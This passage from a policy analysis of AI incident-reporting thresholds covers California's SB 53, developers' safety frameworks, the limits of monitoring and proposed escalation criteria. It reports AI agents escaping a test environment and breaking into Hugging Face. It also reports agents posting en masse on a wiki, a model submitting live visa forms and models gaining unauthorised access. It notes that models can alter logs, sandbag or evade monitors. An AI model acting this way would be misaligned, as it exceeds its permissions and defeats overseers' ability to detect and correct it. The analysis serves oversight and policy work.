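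The four required items are a weak basis for triage. An official reading a report would want to know straight away whether the model was still running, whether anyone else was in danger and how confident the developer was about the cause. The law sets only a minimum for the form, so the office could probably add these questions without an amendment. Making developers answer them fully would be harder, because the law only requires them to report the incident.

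LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises all three state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. This matters most for the deception part of the definition. If a model has altered its own logs, an investigator needs copies that the model could not reach, and the state would have little more than the developer's own account if the developer had deleted them.

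The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), which compares the three laws, is more favourable. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to prescribe exactly how developers must secure their models, but a weaker defence of the incident definition, which is itself a detailed rule and already leaves out many events that would help lawmakers understand how AI is changing.

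### Proposals to widen the definition

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen it. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials had said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

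OpenAI asked for three changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

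Covering training would close a gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that an escape halfway through a new model's first training run did not involve a frontier model. The argument would not work for a new version of an older model, because the law adds together the computing used for both.

The word "could" is also an improvement, since it would cover events before anyone was hurt. But OpenAI's definition closely fits the Hugging Face incident and would leave out different kinds of failure. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the department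 said its systems were never compromised. The model apparently did not need to bypass any security controls, so the episode would probably fall outside OpenAI's definition, and it certainly falls outside the injury-based parts of SB 53.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from a research institute, proposes a wider trigger that would include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious events and a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. A near-miss rule would probably have caught the visa applications, but it would need a minimum severity. Models constantly misbehave in small ways during testing, so without a minimum, a developer could send the state hundreds of reports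 a week about minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials for recommendations on several changes to the law. One proposed change was to update the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarised the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The announcement does not say what level of harm or risk would trigger a report.

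None of these changes had become law by early December. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California passed two AI safety laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but that both concern auditors and leave SB 53 as the state's only law on reporting frontier AI incidents. Four lawmakers have drafted bills that draw on the November recommendations. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom plans another executive order so that agencies can start preparing before the bills pass. An executive order can't change a definition in a statute.

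The decision will probably fall to Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, who has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. If he calls a special session, new rules could take effect immediately. Bills passed in an ordinary session usually take effect the following January, unless two thirds of the legislature vote to treat them as urgent. On the ordinary timetable, a developer whose model weights were stolen in 2027 would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt.

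### Federal reporting

Congress has not required frontier developers to report incidents. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a White House task force on AI said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government, as Hoefer describes. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training.

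The task force's demand does not require an injury, so it is broader than SB 53. But it doesn't define "incident", so a developer has to guess whether the White House wants a report of one wrongly submitted form or only of a hack.

A federal scheme could replace reports to California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, even if it did not require reports to California. If the federal government adopted a lower threshold, it would learn about more incidents, but California might learn about fewer unless the two governments shared reports.

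SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if a defence contract required a company to keep an incident secret, the company might not have to report it to California, even if someone had died.

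## What AI developers' own frameworks commit them to report

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and several companies voluntarily publish other policies. A company could use these documents to promise reports that no law requires, such as telling the government whenever someone steals its model's weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published compliance documents that cover incidents, and OpenAI has added a voluntary policy on disclosing its models' misbehaviour.

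### What a model can do and what has happened

Most thresholds in these frameworks are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm and the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" level before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development.

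An incident threshold concerns an event, and crossing it starts an investigation or a report.

| | Capability threshold | Incident threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | What the model could do | What has happened |
| Main evidence | Tests and expert judgement | Logs, complaints, news reports |
| What follows | Stronger safeguards, or no release | An investigation, and perhaps a report |
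| Example | OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model "critical" for cyberattacks | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |

Serious harm and dangerous capabilities can each occur without the other. A chatbot whose developer correctly rated its capabilities as low could still persuade someone to take a lethal overdose. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might never leave a secure server. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic had a warning to act on, but crossing the threshold would not by itself have been a reportable incident.

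Reporting a dangerous model and reporting a harmful incident are easiest to confuse when a company promises to notify a government. In 2025, Anthropic's policy included a promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second of its safety levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a "critical capability level" and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, where sharing it would make AI safer. Because both promises concern a dangerous model, neither would require the company to tell anyone that a less capable model had broken into a hospital's network.

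When a model reaches one of Google's "alert thresholds," Google assesses how close the model is to a critical capability level and prepares a response. The model may still be far from that level. If it is, and the risks are acceptable, Google may respond by adjusting the alert threshold.

Incidents can still change a capability rating. Google may revise its risk assessments after an incident, and OpenAI lists a serious incident as a possible reason to update the safety report it keeps on a model under EU rules. This is sensible because if staff catch a model disabling its monitor after tests suggested it couldn't, they should stop relying on those tests.

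### What counts as an incident and who decides

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, gives the most detailed public account of how a company handles an incident. If a customer complains that OpenAI's coding agent has deleted another firm's files, for example, staff first decide whether the event qualifies as an "AI safety incident" and how severe it is. A response team then contains the problem and investigates its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also assesses whether the law requires a report or whether other "external outreach" is advisable.

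OpenAI keeps the definitions and severity levels in an internal plan, not in the public framework. It says the plan covers more than the incidents it must legally report. That should help staff take an event seriously before anyone has been hurt, but an outsider can't tell whether the deleted files would count as a minor incident, a severe one or none at all.

OpenAI does not identify who makes the final decision to report, either. It makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with SB 53 and another for the EU Code. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, recommends safeguards for powerful models, but those recommendations concern the models' capabilities rather than incident reporting. In a 2025 survey response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had "escalation thresholds" for incidents, and mentioned withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model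 too flattering. Engineers use such thresholds to decide when to act, which may be long before the company would consider telling a government.

Anthropic separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and its announcement said the framework covers how the company responds to safety incidents. The announcement doesn't define an incident or give a severity scale or deadline. Anthropic's older *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) calls "a voluntary framework", is mostly about assessing models. The contents page of the April version has headings for regular risk reports, external review and governance, but none for incident reporting.

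Anthropic seems to expect legislation to set the rules on incidents. It endorsed SB 53, and in a June proposal for a new law it included a definition of "critical safety incident" and recommended following SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026).

Google's framework uses incidents mainly as evidence for its risk assessments. Its disclosure section describes what Google might share about a model that has reached a critical capability level, such as test results and plans for reducing the risk. The governance section says responsibilities are clearly defined but does not name anyone who holds them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), an earlier version made Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and other bodies responsible for approving response plans. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls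 the new governance section thin and says the framework depends too much on Google's own judgement.

Meta's framework, as of November 2025, left the decision to release a risky model to an unspecified "leadership team", and the institute could not identify any oversight body in xAI's. The Chinese developer Z.ai had no public safety framework, but it told the institute that it had an emergency plan with an activation threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also reported having contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for communicating with them. Z.ai's survey answer is more specific than anything the American companies had published about who responds to an incident, but outsiders can't easily check it.

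### Reports that no law required

Companies disclose some events voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published accounts of criminals and state-backed groups misusing their models. These three and Meta have also agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to their models, and worrying capabilities. Details of how they use the agreement are unclear, and the information they share may not reach governments.

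The limits of voluntary disclosure became clear in September 2026, when outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's framework already allowed for voluntary outreach, but the public learned of the episode from the researchers.

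The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the posts do not clearly fit any reporting category in the EU's Code of Practice. They would not meet SB 53's injury-based tests either, because filling a dormant wiki with posts causes no physical injury. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes an OpenAI statement that it was "past time" to define when and how companies share such incidents.

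On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The policy goes further than the law because a model's behaviour can be worth reporting even if it has caused no measurable harm. It is also the clearest case of a developer setting its own incident threshold, although OpenAI still decides which behaviour meets it.

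Anthropic has also disclosed more than it had to. Hoefer notes that the company itself told the government about the visa applications and several other unintended actions during testing. Such disclosures are valuable, but it is difficult to know how many similar events a company has not disclosed.

### Finding the incident in the first place

A company can't report an event that nobody has noticed. To see how AI companies monitor their models after release, Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety and security frameworks of eleven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

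About half of the companies described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. Eight clearly offered bug bounties, which are payments to people who find flaws, and six clearly described channels for reporting problems to the company. The amount of detail varied a lot. Amazon described round-the-clock security centres and a response process for AI safety incidents, while Cohere said it had an incident response plan but gave no operational details. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described ways to trace a problem downstream, for example when another company's product uses the model.

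The survey covers what companies say publicly, so a company with a short framework may still monitor its models well. It also includes little about reports to governments. A "reporting channel" in the survey lets a user tell Microsoft about a problem, but it does not commit Microsoft to telling a regulator.

Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered faults in running services, so the share could be quite different for a model that hides what it is doing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

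Developers can take months to notice an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts of tests in which the models had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). A reporting clock that starts when the developer learns of an incident would have started about seven months after this fourth one occurred.

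Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but less so about misbehaviour that leaves no such signs in the transcript. The result also depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of itself.

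*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The outside reviewers, who work at METR, tentatively agreed, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

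Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, their doubts are a good reason not to treat a low number of reported incidents as proof that few occurred.

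### The complaint about OpenAI's risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by not following its own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then the full model, and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers that its framework describes. The framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but defines no tiers for it and describes OpenAI's approach to that risk as exploratory.

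OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI has some defence in the wording of its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework says that OpenAI uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but it does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. The complaint seems strongest on loss of control, because the framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk. If the published results don't mention loss of control, readers cannot check that OpenAI made the estimate.

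The complaint is about capability assessments, so it doesn't show that OpenAI failed to report an incident. The Midas Project could compare a public promise with the documents OpenAI published for each model. A similar complaint about incidents would be much harder to make because outsiders haven't seen OpenAI's plan for handling them.

### How binding the commitments are

As METR explains, a large developer's commitments in its SB 53 framework are legally binding. Breaking them can bring the same fine as failing to report an incident. For example, if OpenAI stopped investigating the causes of incidents, California could sue it for breaking its own framework, even if none of the incidents met the state's reporting threshold.

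OpenAI's promise to report incidents adds much less, because it mostly covers reports the law already requires. OpenAI also promises other outreach when it thinks this is advisable, but that would be nearly impossible to enforce. Google's promise would also be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that a company did not "aim" to do something.

The law also gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the binding document. If a developer promised in its SB 53 framework to report every theft of model weights within a day, it could be fined for taking two days, whereas breaking the same promise in a voluntary policy would mainly put its reputation at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legally required framework separate from their voluntary policy. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework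 may go further, and Anthropic says much the same about its two policies.

Even binding commitments can change. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. OpenAI's misalignment policy is voluntary, so the company could narrow it without having to ask a regulator if disclosing incidents like the one on the wiki became too embarrassing.

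## Translating sensitivity and probability of misuse to AI incidents

The laws and policies on AI incidents cover a few dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of model weights under the EU's Code of Practice, but none has a general test for them. Canada's breach test could be a model for one because it deals with predicted harm. However, its two factors, sensitivity and probability of misuse, describe data, so both need new definitions before a developer could apply them to an AI system.

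### The adapted test

For AI incidents, sensitivity becomes the harm the model or capability could do. A developer would judge this by what the model can do without its safeguards, because a thief may remove them and a runaway agent may already have got past them. Sensitivity also depends on which systems the model can reach. A model that only plays chess with website visitors is far less sensitive than the same model with access to a hospital's drug orders.

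Probability of misuse becomes the chance that the event leads to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Most of a breach regulator's questions carry over:

| Question about a data breach | Question about an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Who has the data? | Who is using the model, or is it acting on its own? |
| Did someone take it on purpose? | Did someone attack the system, or did the model keep trying to get around its limits? |
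| Has anyone opened or used it? | Has anyone run the model, or has it acted outside the developer's systems? |
| How long was it exposed? | How long did the model run unsupervised, and are there other copies? |
| Has the company got it back? | Has the developer stopped the model, and can it undo what the model did? |

Stopping a model and undoing its effects are separate problems. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, divide recovery into four layers. Suppose an AI agent that schedules operations for a hospital cancels hundreds of them and changes the administrator's password:

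1. **Containment.** Staff can stop further cancellations by unplugging the server.
2. **Control.** They can't direct the agent again until they recover the password.
3. **Technical state.** They can restore the schedule if they have a backup.
4. **Society.** Patients who no longer trust the hospital may stay away for years.

The paper scores each layer from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible). Nobody knows the true scores on the first day, so the assessor starts with the highest score that fits the evidence and revises it later. This follows an argument that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made about environmental damage in 1974. When the consequences of an act are uncertain and may be permanent, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep other options open. The same reasoning favors early reporting, because a developer can withdraw a false alarm but can't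 reverse permanent harm by reporting it late.

The scoring is too strict in one respect. If nobody can restore control, the paper treats the later layers as completely irreversible as well. But a firm might permanently lose control of a small agent, wipe the server it ran on and recover every file from a backup, which few people would call irreversible harm.

### A formula for combining the factors

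A simple way to combine the two factors, meant only as an illustration, is to report an event when

**p × L × r > c**

Here p is the chance that the event leads to harm, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that loss a report could prevent, and c is the cost of reporting the event and handling the report. The left side is the loss a report would prevent on average. To include deaths in L, someone has to put a money value on a life, as governments do when they decide whether a road-safety scheme is worth its cost.

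Suppose a report costs $20,000 in staff time at the company and the authority, and would prevent a tenth of the loss. The break-even probability is then c ÷ (L × r):

| Possible loss | Report if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% |
| $10 million | 2% |
| $100 million | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

A report costs about the same to write whether the possible loss is a million dollars or a billion, so the probability required for reporting should fall as the possible loss rises. A single threshold for every event would exclude some that are worth reporting. For example, Australia interprets "likely" as more probable than not, so a 10% chance of a billion-dollar loss would not qualify, even though a $20,000 report would prevent $10 million of harm on average.

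The value of r depends on how much harm a report can still prevent. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Once OpenAI had stopped the models, a report could do little about the damage at Hugging Face, but it could prompt other developers to check their test environments for similar weaknesses. A sensible estimate of r would include the harm that a report prevents elsewhere.

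*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) would go further and base reporting on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. An unexpected escape could be worth reporting on that basis even if the escaped model was too weak to do much harm. The formula undervalues such a report because it is applied to one event at a time.

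### Why nobody could apply the formula directly

Estimates of the probability of misuse are mostly guesses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post on discussions with industry and regulators, warns readers to "beware the analogy" with nuclear power and aviation, which use precise probabilistic thresholds. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from decades of data on thousands of similar pumps, but there is no comparable data on stolen frontier models.

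Uncertainty about the probability of harm matters less when the possible loss is very large. A developer may not know whether the chance of a billion-dollar loss is 1% or 10%, but should report in either case because both are far above the 0.02% threshold. The uncertainty matters more near the threshold, where one analyst could reasonably estimate 0.2% and another 0.002%, leading to opposite decisions about reporting.

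As with data breaches, the company making the estimate has an interest in keeping it low. Suppose reporting would cost the developer $5 million in business. Even if it cared about strangers' losses as much as its own, it would report a possible billion-dollar loss only if the chance was above about 5%, which is 250 times the threshold in the table. In practice, it could write down a smaller probability, and nobody could prove the number wrong.

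Fines for not reporting would help, but fines for what a report reveals could make the problem worse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. It finds that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to explain what went wrong. It suggests that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

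False alarms are the other difficulty. At the break-even point for a billion-dollar loss, 4,999 of every 5,000 reports concern events that never cause the loss. The 5,000 reports cost $100 million and prevent $100 million of harm on average, assuming the authority handles every one properly. If it could investigate only 500 of them, chosen more or less at random, r would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and the break-even probability would rise to 0.2%. Large numbers of weak reports therefore make each good report less useful. Gomez and colleagues add that escalating events on thin evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process.

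### Rules that need less guesswork

Lawmakers could keep the formula's main lesson, that worse harms should be reported at lower probabilities, without asking anyone to calculate p. For example, they could require a developer to report an incident unless it can show that harm is unlikely, as HIPAA and the GDPR do for data breaches.

The Hugging Face incident shows why this is needed. Only SB 53's deception category could have covered it. Arnold and Llerena thought it was debatable whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to elicit deception, and they expected the required increase in catastrophic risk to be the hardest condition to meet. They objected that the law requires a developer to know things that only a report and an investigation would reveal.

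A presumption that covered every AI error would give the authority too many reports to handle. The default could instead depend on sensitivity, as the Sedona Conference proposed for breach laws. If a model rated "critical" for cyberattacks were found on an unknown server, its developer would have to report unless it could show that harm was very unlikely. If an airline's chatbot had overpaid some refunds, the airline would have to report only if serious harm was likely. Sensitivity ratings would mostly come from tests the developer ran before the incident, when it had less reason to play down the danger.

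Observable facts can also replace estimates. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new human subtype of flu, without assessing how serious it is. For other outbreaks, officials answer four questions on issues such as severity and the risk of international spread, and must report the outbreak if at least two answers are "yes". Countries must report within 24 hours of assessing an event, even if they have not confirmed its cause.

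*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds a similar approach in other security-critical sectors, which define incidents by clear criteria and include near misses. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board requires some malfunctions to be reported even if they harm nobody.

Gomez and colleagues propose three AI events that would trigger immediate escalation without proof of harm:

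- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone copies the weights of a model that would significantly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed containment.
- A developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

These are much easier to apply than a 0.02% probability, but people could still disagree about what "expert-level" and "significantly" mean. Regulators could reduce this disagreement by listing the covered models in advance. They would have to update the list often, and it will always miss some new dangers, so it works better alongside a presumption than in place of one.

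Misjudging an incident does less harm when the first report is short. The EU's NIS2 law requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for AI when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. They would also require light reporting for a wide range of events and more burdensome disclosures for only a narrow set. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise suggests requesting more supporting documents for more severe incidents.

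If a first notice costs $2,000 to write and read, the break-even probability for a million-dollar loss falls from 20% to 2%. The saving disappears if officials follow up every notice with a full investigation, so the notice needs enough detail for them to tell urgent cases from trivial ones, though rough categories would do. Wallace and Burnett's *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*, a white paper from a company that sells incident-management software, suggests recording the worst credible harm, a likelihood range and the reason harm did not occur.

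### Testing criteria on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues' April 2026 paper is the most developed attempt to turn such ideas into a procedure. It covers when an AI incident needs an international response. That threshold is higher than the one for notifying a national regulator, so an incident that falls below it might still warrant a national report.

The researchers reviewed the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice, SB 53 and eight schemes from fields such as public health, finance and aviation. They considered 27 possible criteria, kept eight and arranged them as a flowchart:

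1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as defence?
3. Does it meet one of the three immediate triggers?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm, the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading in a way that needs international action?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm that affects other countries?
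8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen to other systems?

An incident that meets an immediate trigger goes straight to escalation. A near miss under the last criterion produces only an alert to share information or offer help.

The team then worked through ten real incidents and variations on them. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The results were clearest for distinct, severe events in which AI's role was easy to trace, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code.

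The most instructive alert involved Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which give access to accounts. They disclosed the flaw responsibly, so the actual harm scored 2 or 3 out of 5, but a criminal could have caused harm at level 4 or 5. The incident met the near-miss criterion but would not have met a threshold based on actual harm.

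An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin led to no action. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. The researchers conclude that AI's part in such a plot is hard to establish afterwards, because the police and intelligence services hold the evidence. This is a good reason to act when a developer sees a model give dangerous help.

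According to the paper, existing rules may miss incidents because they require confirmed harm, assess incidents one at a time, and use legal terms that nobody can test quickly. The paper's example of such a term is the EU AI Act's "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer could monitor for this, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what would breach each one, and identify signs of a breach in the developer's data. The paper recommends choosing measurable substitutes in advance and testing them on past incidents.

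The framework's own test results show how hard it is to apply criteria consistently. One passage explains that the images from Grok qualified for escalation because their combined harm was severe enough, while another explains that they never reached the severe level and qualified because the harm crossed borders. The framework excludes no fields, yet an incident involving military targeting systems was discarded because the systems were military. These may be drafting errors, but a regulator working against a deadline would probably make similar ones.

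Ten incidents are also too few to show how often the method would raise false alarms. The researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves, with no agreed set of right answers to check against. The exercise gives stronger evidence that current triggers have gaps than that these eight criteria would fill them.

### Adding up related incidents

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a rule for many small failures that add up to a large one, but the EU's financial sector does. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a technology failure at a bank is "major" if it affects a critical service and passes certain numerical thresholds. These include 10% of clients or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of 24 hours, and €100,000 in costs.

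DORA also treats a group of smaller incidents as major if they share an apparent root cause and together meet the criteria within a rolling six-month period. Firms must check for such groups every month. If the same faulty component made a bank's payment app fail for a few thousand customers in January, March and May, the bank might have to report the three failures together even if it didn't have to report any of them alone.

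The formula supports this approach. Suppose a flaw in an airline's chatbot lets fraudsters claim refunds, and each attempt has a 50% chance of costing $5,000. If a report would prevent a tenth of the loss, reporting a single attempt would save $250 on average, less than the $20,000 cost of reporting. A single report covering 200 attempts would save $50,000 on average, more than the cost.

The total harm from small risks to many people is not always large enough to justify a report. In the Best Buy case, Alberta's commissioner expected about two fraud victims among two million people but did not estimate their losses. If each victim lost $1,000, a report that prevented a tenth of the total loss would save $200.

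For AI, Gomez and colleagues would group incidents by three kinds of root cause, each with its own time window:

| Shared cause | Example | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Several products run on the same faulty model | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Different companion chatbots harm the same kind of user | About 60 days |
| Capability | Models from different developers all flatter users into bad decisions | About 90 days |

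These windows seem short. A bank can see all of its own failures and still has six months to connect them, while a pattern across several AI developers would probably take longer to notice. The paper acknowledges that investigators linked a set of Russian influence campaigns only months or years after the individual incidents, by which time every window would have closed. Its categories also leave out a shared attacker, which connected those campaigns.

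A single developer can reliably check only for shared technical causes, because it doesn't see its competitors' incidents. The other two checks need a central body that receives reports from several companies, including reports of events that look minor on their own. That body would also need a rule for counting recurring failures, because treating them as one incident or many can decide whether a threshold is met. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The AI Incident Database records one incident for each distinct type of failure and treats notable repeats as variants. A regulator using the same method would also need to record the number of repeats, or ten thousand harmful replies could be counted as one incident.

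### Where the comparison with data breaches fails

An AI incident, unlike the theft of a customer database, may harm people whom no one can name in advance. The developer therefore has to estimate harm to a population it can't identify or count, which makes L nearly as uncertain as p.

The people who suffer the harm may be the first to notice it. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, which can affect farm workers, shoppers and the environment. American pesticide reporting draws on poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies. An AI threshold that applied only to what developers knew would exclude much of what a hospital or a bank could report.

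A public notice of an AI incident also does less good than a breach letter, because a family could do almost nothing to protect itself from, say, a stolen model that can help design a pathogen. A notice is more useful to organisations that can act on it, such as a software company that can fix a flaw a model has found. Arnold and Llerena would let governments warn vulnerable companies directly.

Unlike leaked personal data, an AI system might try to avoid detection. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which models appeared to comply while pursuing other aims, or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A low capability rating or a log with no suspicious activity is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding that a file on a recovered laptop was never opened. A model's sensitivity also changes faster than that of most personal data. A stolen model may be dangerous at first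 but ordinary a year later, when anyone can download one as good, or it may become more dangerous because someone has connected it to better tools.

Because victims can rarely protect themselves, r depends heavily on who receives the report. Arnold and Llerena warn that sending reports to a state agency with limited authority would incur most of the cost of reporting but bring little of the benefit. If such an agency could prevent only a thousandth of a billion-dollar loss, the break-even probability would rise from 0.02% to 2%. A government that wants a low threshold therefore also has to give someone the power and staff to act on the reports.

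## Where the line belongs for loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had given them a hacking test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck searched for the answers on other people's computers.

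The break-in alarmed governments on both sides of the Atlantic but injured nobody, so it is a hard case for any rule that requires reporting only after harm has occurred.

### The Hugging Face incident

The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, which it was not supposed to be able to do |
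| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 10–12 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
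| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face |
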